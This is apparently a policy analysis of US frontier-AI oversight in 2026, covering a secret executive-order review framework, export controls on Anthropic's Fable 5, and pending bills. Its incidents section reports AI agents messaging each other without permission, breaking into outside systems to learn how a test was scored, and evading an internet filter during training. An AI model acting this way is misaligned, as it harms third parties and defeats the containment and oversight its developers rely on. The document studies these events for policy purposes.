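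Governments can retreat as well. CAISI lost its public voice in June 2026 without any change in the law. In April, the White House had asked its new director to resign within days of his starting. Some officials attributed this to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the office more money and influence, according to AP, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

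A developer deciding whether to share bad news has to consider who else in the government could read it, and whether they might use it against the company in an unrelated dispute. Larkfield would need to know this even if it trusted CAISI's engineers with an embarrassing test result.

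## The US executive order of June 2026 and its confidential framework

The public terms of the testing agreements concern models that already exist. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also lets a developer consult officials about a model still under development. It comes closer to pre-notification than any other American scheme so far. But the White House has shared the rules for carrying it out with only a few companies. Before the end of June, the government had made one developer withdraw two models and asked another to limit a release.

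### What section 3 of the order provides

The White House order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can perform advanced cyber operations. Officials also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

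Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

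Asking whether a model is covered is the part of the order most like pre-notification. If Larkfield discovered its model's hacking ability in March, it could ask at once, while it was still training the model and could still tighten security. However, the order sets no deadline for the answer. It also doesn't require Larkfield to describe its training plans or hand over its own test results, and it doesn't address what happens if the model improves after officials decide that it isn't covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them.

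Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. Limits on use may matter as much as secrecy, because the NSA has its own reasons to want a model that is good at hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum three days after the order directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Larkfield would want a written promise that officials won't keep a copy they received for testing and use it elsewhere.

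The last clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers only section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so it does not promise that the government will never stop a release. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials leaked Larkfield's secrets, the company would have to rely on a contract or on another law, such as the one that forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

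### When the 30 days run

The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Many accounts instead describe it as a period before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that companies would submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to the public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before public release, which is true but omits the partners.

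Suppose Larkfield plans to give its model to some banks and power companies on 1 May and to everyone on 1 June. Under the order, officials could have it from 1 April. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, they would get it on 2 May, a day after the banks. The earlier date gives officials an extra month of warning and a chance to influence who the first outside users are.

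The order leaves open what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases a model to the public. The 30 days is a maximum, so Larkfield could hand over its model two days before the partners received it and still be within the order's terms.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign a similar order in May but called it off at the last minute. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text. Section 3 matches the June version almost word for word, including the licensing clause, except that it would have given the government access for up to 90 days.

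Gizmodo relays two explanations from the press. One is that the heads of the largest AI companies couldn't attend the ceremony. The other is that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could help China catch up, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign.

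The shorter period limits what a review can achieve. Suppose officials need 25 days to test a model, Larkfield needs 20 to fix what they find, and officials need another 10 to check the repair. That takes 55 days, which fits within 90 days but not 30. In a 30-day review, Larkfield would get the test results five days before its partners got the model. The American and British testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 probably had up to 54 days and still warned that they might have underestimated the model.

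A 90-day wait would have hurt the developer commercially, though. A company's best model may lead the market for only a few months, and a rival that declined to take part could release its own model during the wait.

### What is known of the framework

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the administration did not intend to publish the framework.

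Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several people briefed on the meetings by participants or officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds the account of another person familiar with the briefing. The table separates these reports from the government's own statements.

| Subject | Status | What is known |
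|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Official, in the order | Classified; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Access | Official, in the order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Completion | Official, from an unnamed White House official | Finished by 1 August |
| Models covered | Reported | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
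| Open models | Reported | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them once they are released |
| Timing | Reported | Officials encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to public release |
| Staff access | Reported | Limited during the 30 days |
| Security | Reported | High-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Reviewers | Reported | Officials from several offices |
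| Trusted partners | Unknown | No public list or criteria; foreign governments may or may not qualify |

The May draft leaked in full, but no complete copy of the framework seems to have leaked by 10 September, when CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

The order's best feature is that a developer can ask about a model still under development, but the reported focus on nearly finished models undermines it. Officials apparently don't want early versions. They may have good reasons, since tests of a partly trained model can be misleading and a small staff can't examine every version. Still, by the time a model is almost ready, Larkfield has spent most of the money and told its customers to expect a release. The government has therefore combined a short review with a late start. In merger control, officials with fixed deadlines did the opposite and moved their questions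 to an earlier stage.

Leaving out open models is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review, because nobody can recall a model once the developer has published its parameters. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry US officials most. A voluntary American scheme would have done little about those models anyway, because few Chinese companies would give the NSA an unreleased model. In practice, the exclusion mainly affects American developers of open models. It spares them a delay, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

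The reported limit on staff access is ambiguous. Nolan reads it as applying to the developer's employees. If she is right, it would be a rare American rule on internal deployment, but it would last at most 30 days and begin after staff may have used the model for months. But the order mentions insider risk among the conditions for government access, so the limit could equally apply to government employees.

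### The export-control order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the weeks before the release testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations. The law firm HSF Kramer adds that the government had a preview of the model. Anthropic had therefore done much of what the government would later ask of developers under the framework, before the framework existed.

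At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, within days of the release, Anthropic received a letter directing it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. The directive applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

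The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company said that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other models could find them too. In its later post, Anthropic (2026) lists some models that could reproduce the demonstration, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Other researchers could check that claim, but officials may have had evidence they didn't share.

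The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the directive applied to Anthropic's own staff. HSF Kramer describes "is informed" letters, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The directive was probably such a letter, because The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department later dropped a "licence requirement". But Anthropic's statement of 12 June refers only to "national security authorities" and names no regulation. HSF Kramer believes the government had never before used export controls to keep foreigners from using a frontier model.

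On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and most customers lost access for about 19. Bove (2026) reports two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while The Next Web reports roughly three.

What Anthropic gave in return is less clear. It worked closely with the government while training a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks the behaviour in the report. The Next Web also mentions a set of security commitments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He announced this approval, which was made under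 a different law, four weeks after a presidential order had disclaimed any power to license models.

Anthropic did not go to court, but one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. In an earlier dispute, the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Whether that dispute influenced the directive is unknown.

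### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In OpenAI's case, no formal order is publicly known. In the last full week of June, the company released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers. Axios and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, attribute this to a request from the US government. HSF Kramer dates the first press reports to 25 June and treats the request as reported rather than established.

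General release came on 9 July, according to Forlini, so the restricted period lasted about two weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article by an AI policy consultant (De Mooy, 2026), reports that about 100 organisations had access. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. These dates come from press accounts, so they are less certain than those for Fable 5, which come from the company.

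The request to OpenAI came while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, which makes it harder to be sure that OpenAI's delay was voluntary, though the company might have chosen a staged release anyway. The events otherwise appear to fit how a non-binding consultation should work. Officials raised a concern, OpenAI delayed its general release while they looked into it, and the model then reached the public.

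### How voluntary was it?

A developer that receives a request from officials has to guess what will happen if it refuses, and it may agree even when it thinks the officials are wrong. In an invented example, a developer expects to earn $4 million a day from a new model, and officials ask it to delay the general release by 14 days. If the partners who get the model first pay little, agreeing would cost the developer $56 million in lost sales. Refusing might bring a 19-day shutdown, which would cost $76 million. The developer would agree only if it thought the chance of a shutdown was higher than 56 ÷ 76, or about 74%.

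But customers who lose a product overnight may not come back. If their departure cost another $300 million, a shutdown would cost $376 million, and Larkfield would agree if the chance of a shutdown was above 56 ÷ 376, or about 15%. After June 2026, few lawyers would tell a developer that this chance was negligible. De Mooy writes that laboratories likely decided that resisting would cost more than complying, and HSF Kramer takes a similar view of the threat export controls pose to companies that stay out of the review.

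But the evidence doesn't show that the government punishes developers for refusing a review. Both companies were cooperating, and no developer is publicly known to have declined a review and then faced a sanction. The government could also argue that it received a report about Fable 5's safeguards after the release, and that earlier conversations shouldn't prevent it from acting on new facts. The European Commission keeps the same freedom when it reviews mergers.

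Cooperation gave Anthropic no visible protection, which is the more damaging lesson for early review. A foreign investor that files with CFIUS and obtains clearance can normally rely on it, but Anthropic got a letter that didn't explain the problem and left it no time to answer. Larkfield might conclude that it should keep talking to officials to make a sudden order less likely, or that it should tell them less because they could use what they learn to support such an order. HSF Kramer suggests the first, noting that cooperation may have ended the restrictions faster than a lawsuit would have. That is plausible, but it concerns getting restrictions lifted after the government has imposed them.

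Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company isn't neutral, because its rivals would also have to follow the rules, but its request conflicts with the idea that developers always prefer informal arrangements.

### Testing in the United States before Britain

City AM, a London business newspaper, reported in September on a request that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The executive order doesn't mention Britain or any sequence of testing by different governments. But if a friendly government counts as one of the order's "other trusted partners", it gets a model only after the American government's period with it. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government qualified, and the British government did not respond to its questions.

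The order of the reviews would matter to Britain. If American officials had Larkfield's model from 1 April to 1 May and the public release stayed on 1 June, UK AISI would have a month with a version that Larkfield's partners were already using. If the Americans received the model late, Larkfield might shorten UK AISI's review rather than postpone the release.

The earlier arrangement was valuable partly because the two teams worked side by side, as when the American testers used a British attack on Claude. If the British test later, they can still find problems the Americans missed, but the teams can't combine methods as they go unless the US government shares its findings. American officials may want to go first for reasons other than rivalry, such as keeping knowledge of a newly discovered weakness in American systems within a small group. Testing at the same time, with separate rules for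 the most sensitive results, would meet that concern and disadvantage the British less.

### Secret information and secret rules

The administration's approach keeps from the public both what companies tell the government about their models and how the review works. Few people object to protecting what companies disclose. Early review depends on that protection, and every older system keeps trade secrets confidential, though the NRC makes companies justify each request for confidentiality. The secrecy about the review extends to which models are covered, who decides, how long it takes and what may follow.

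Governments can keep a company's plans confidential and still publish the rules for reviewing them, as the older systems do. DG Competition publishes its guide to pre-notification, though it won't discuss a secret merger with outsiders. The deadlines for CFIUS's comments are also public, even though the law forbids it to disclose what companies file.

A White House official responded in August, telling Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified, and that it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House has since argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to remain secret, according to TechRadar.

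That argument is strong for the benchmark. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to avoid a high score, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the United States most. The argument is much weaker for a deadline or the name of an office, because a hostile hacker gains nothing from knowing that officials must answer Larkfield within ten days.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing to obtain the framework. In August it filed federal public records requests for the text, the legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced the lawsuit, against four federal bodies, on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) also objects to GOLD EAGLE, a permanent body that four agencies set up in July to coordinate between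 government and industry. The public has seen only a short press release about it. In an accompanying motion, Protect Democracy (2026) states that the agencies had not responded substantively to its requests. The suit could make the government publish the rules, or at least explain which parts it considers exempt.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories accept that he may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they want to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also point out that Congress is writing laws on the same subject without having seen the administration's rules.

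### The advantage to large companies

The same letter argues that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) similarly argues that a company that knows what officials look for can prepare its tests and paperwork before it finishes training, while one that doesn't may discover late that its model needs 30 days it hadn't planned for.

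Reports differ on how open the process is to smaller companies. Forlini's sources said a variety of them were at the August meeting, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. Both can be true if officials invited a few small firms and left out most.

Exclusion also has some benefits. A company with a less advanced model avoids the delay, the questions and the risk of a leak. Exclusion hurts a small company mainly because it can't tell when its models will become advanced enough to be covered, and it has no say in who becomes a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray notes that the choice of partners could create tiers, with some businesses getting the best models earlier than their competitors. A bank that uses Larkfield's model to repair its systems in May is safer than one that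 has to wait until June. So far, nobody outside the process knows how to apply to become a trusted partner.

Some critics want an agency other than the NSA in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told reporters that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian office, so moving the designation to one could make the tests worse. Publishing the procedure would address much of her objection while leaving the designation with the NSA.

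Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the order will lead to something close to a de facto licence. He expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The comparison is fair on arbitrariness, since the Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule at least had a published threshold, fixed dates and a comment period. It is too early to tell whether the new approach will be more burdensome.

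### Public thresholds and classified methods

De Mooy points to export control as a compromise. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. She proposes pairing the secret AI benchmark with a similar public screen.

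The screen might be a compute threshold, which Larkfield could check before training. A threshold would miss a smaller model that became dangerous through post-training, so De Mooy would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks after material changes. For example, officials might announce that developers should ask for a determination if a model, with its safeguards off, solves more than 40% of a named public set of hacking tasks. If Larkfield's model solved 55%, the company would know to ask. Officials would then run the classified tests and might find that the model isn't dangerous.

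Developers could try to stay under such a threshold. A rival whose model solves 38% of the tasks might reach 50% with better tools or more attempts, but would have a strong incentive not to try them. The rules would have to specify the tools and the number of attempts, and officials would need to replace the tasks as models improved. Even so, a developer could be blamed for manipulating a public test, but not for missing a threshold it didn't know.

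The directive against Fable 5 departed from this tradition. Nobody had published a threshold for models, and the directive was a letter to one company instead of a rule. HSF Kramer warns that such letters make the requirements volatile. Most export controls now rest on a law that also exempts them from much of the usual court review of agency decisions. If the directive relied on that law, Anthropic would have found it harder to challenge the decision than most regulated companies do.

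De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Officials could reply that a truly voluntary review leaves nothing to appeal, because Larkfield may ignore what they say, but that wouldn't be true of a decision on trusted partners or a finding that leads to export controls. She also proposes that a review should end in one of a few defined outcomes, and that the developer may release its model if officials run out of time. This default would give Larkfield the certainty that merging companies get from a legal deadline, though it could tempt a busy agency to object just to prevent an automatic release.

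### How it compares with pre-filing consultation elsewhere

| Feature | Example from an older system | Order 14409 and what is known of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Talks while plans can change | The FDA meets companies before human trials | Developers may ask about models under development; officials reportedly prefer nearly finished ones |
| A responsible team | The European Commission assigns a case team | Several offices reportedly take part, and the NSA director decides which models are covered |
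| A deadline for officials | CFIUS sometimes has ten business days to comment on a draft | Access lasts up to 30 days; the order sets no deadline for a determination or for results |
| Usable advice | The NRC writes a safety evaluation of a topical report | Officials share assessments as they see fit |
| Later changes | CFIUS requires a final certificate that covers new information | The order contains no duty to report changes |
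| Protection for cooperating | Clearance by CFIUS normally prevents a second review | The order provides none |
| Confidentiality | A statute protects what companies tell CFIUS | The order calls for protection, but the terms are secret |

The order gets the basic form right because it allows contact during development, gives the government access before other outsiders and doesn't require its consent for release. The unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps in the table, and it could serve the companies that have read it better than the public record suggests. Six companies signed a separate accord in September that concerns their internal controls and outside auditors. On 3 December, officials were still agreeing on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

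As far as outsiders can tell, though, the framework is closer to early access to a product than to consultation on a project. Officials see a nearly finished model for a short time, the developer isn't guaranteed a response, and neither side has a known duty to resume discussions when the model changes. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provides no new money and doesn't settle who will do some of the technical work, so the reviews may also be superficial.

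Publishing a few pages on procedure would improve the framework more than another 60 days of access would. The most useful additions would be a deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, a list of changes that require a new conversation, and a rule that, except in an emergency, officials will explain a concern and hear the company before turning to other powers. The government has reason to refuse that rule, since it can't know in advance how fast it will have to act. But without it, a developer like Larkfield that finds something alarming in March has to weigh the help officials might give against the risk that its report will lead to a letter with a 90-minute deadline.

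## Incidents during development and the bills that followed, July to December 2026

The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 come just before outsiders receive a model, which makes sense only if the model can't affect outsiders earlier. In July 2026, less than six weeks after President Trump signed the order, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins during its own tests. Members of Congress responded with bills that would let the government examine or halt AI projects still under way, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

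### Break-ins during tests and training

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open-source models. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the attack happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

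Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering its role, those 72 hours would have begun a week after the attack ended, so such a duty works only if developers watch their own tests closely.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. Anthropic used one of the models only internally, and harmful software from another ran on 15 systems. The earliest test was in April, at least 91 days before the public disclosure. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

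Press Trust of India describes a smaller incident on 20 September. During a training run, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within five days.

It is much less clear when the companies first told governments about such incidents. For example, it is still unknown whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the Australian breach. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI 2026).

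Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast points out. It would therefore probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

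The exception for testing exists because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and officials don't need a report each time they succeed. Congress could limit the exception to tests that affect no one outside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Trump replied two days later that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

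Amodei's first step was to place third-party evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working on site during training could read incident records and early test results that the company has no duty to share. In July, such an evaluator might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages before they attacked Hugging Face.

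Officials would not necessarily learn what an evaluator finds, because the evaluator is a private third party and its contract with the company determines what it may tell the government. Larkfield could show an evaluator everything and let it report only to Larkfield's board. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has kept this kind of pledge until an evaluator publishes something.

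Continuous access also has a technical advantage, because an evaluator who has followed a model since early training can compare it with previous versions, while officials who first see it a month before release have only the last one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that the systems now do more of the work autonomously.

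### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

The safety cases that Belfield proposed for training runs would be especially useful before a large reinforcement learning run, because agents in such a run attempt tasks a huge number of times and may have access to software tools.

Larkfield's safety case might claim that its agents can't reach outside systems, that staff would notice if one did, and that they could stop the run in time. Larkfield would have to support each claim with evidence, and an assessor would look for gaps. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out on each attempt and the run includes a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets out is:

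1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Larkfield might consider a one-in-a-million risk per attempt negligible, but a good assessor would ask for the risk over the whole run. The attempts would not be fully independent, since one weakness in the software could let many agents out.

After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". A safety case would set out a company's reasons for confidence in its safeguards, so that outsiders could test them. A company could start by showing its safety cases to officials in confidence. It would have to update them whenever its engineers changed the tasks or gave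 the agents new tools, so that they still described the current run.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September also relies on private auditors. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". On 3 December his AI task force met the companies to agree on dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
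|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

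The planned controls address the kind of failure that occurred in July, but their order is odd because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit. The schedule includes no date for sending the auditor's findings to the government.

When Larkfield hires an auditor, the company can usually decide how much access to give and whom to hire next year. Government evaluators answer to officials, who may have powers to act on the findings, but government evaluation also carries risks of leaks and political misuse that a private auditor mostly avoids. Several of the bills would combine the two approaches by having private evaluators do the work while the government licenses or registers them and can require them to report certain findings.

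### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. The commerce secretary's announcement in June that his office had approved Fable 5 supports that comparison.

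In October Schiff had said he wanted "protocols and monitors" to ensure that frontier models develop safely, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. A release licence does this only indirectly, because Larkfield could train a model and let its staff use it for months before applying. A refusal at that point would be very expensive, so Larkfield would have a strong reason to talk to officials earlier, and informal consultation would probably develop around the licence as it did around merger filings.

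The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further into development. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.) The representatives' draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

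The draft would also let CAISI require a company to state and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities or its inputs to development may grow. If Larkfield's limit were a rise of 10 percentage points a month on a set of hacking tasks, and a month of reinforcement learning took the score from 40% to 60%, Larkfield would have broken its limit before anyone outside the company had used the model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

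They consider this the strongest of the three congressional bills but say its timing is its biggest problem. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A company with an eight-month development cycle could finish two models in that time.

### The two versions of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis, the bill would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only internally could therefore avoid the audit, even if its models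 were just as capable.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, though they could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks too, including those from internal use (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). State attorneys general could ask to receive reports, which would let more officials act on them but also create more opportunities for leaks.

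*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the same scale of deaths, injuries and damage as California's law. The bill's definition covers development, storage and use, so it can apply before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary could also suspend development or internal use if either presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

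Trahan reworked the bill in November without Obernolte's formal support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill would now expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The new version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would learn more about development than under the MONITOR Act but have less control over ordinary releases.

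Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how much AI systems contribute to developing later models. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The tracking would help officials see where the industry is heading, but they might still miss a hazard in one company's project.

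### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately circulated its own bill, which builds on its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework proposes that developers disclose test results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation to what California and New York already require.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft. The June framework would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research each year. Under the bill, they would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review them regularly and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

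According to CNA, the 72 hours start when the evaluators complete their assessment. If they first see an alarming result at Larkfield on 10 March and finish on 20 April, the department might not hear about it until 23 April. Requiring evaluators to report a serious finding as soon as they have good evidence for it would remove most of that delay.

Under the proposal, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend development, release or internal use. Anthropic would almost certainly prefer this process to the 90-minute deadline it received in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law &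 AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | Very large models and high AI revenue or spending |
| Stage it reaches | Release | Development, internal use and release | Reports on internal use and at deployment; emergency orders at any stage | Regular evaluation, public reports on new models, incident reports |
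| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Early consultation | Not in the published summary | No separate stage, but evaluators would be on site | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary |
| Confidentiality | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary | Developers may redact public reports | Not in the published summary |
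| Power to stop | Refusal of approval | The commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The summaries don't describe a stage at which a developer could show officials an uncertain plan and get a first opinion without legal consequences. Congress may be leaving this to be worked out in practice. But developers will be more careful about what they say if the same department can stop their work. A bill that grants this power should therefore also specify how officials may use what developers tell them in confidence.

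### Objections and replies

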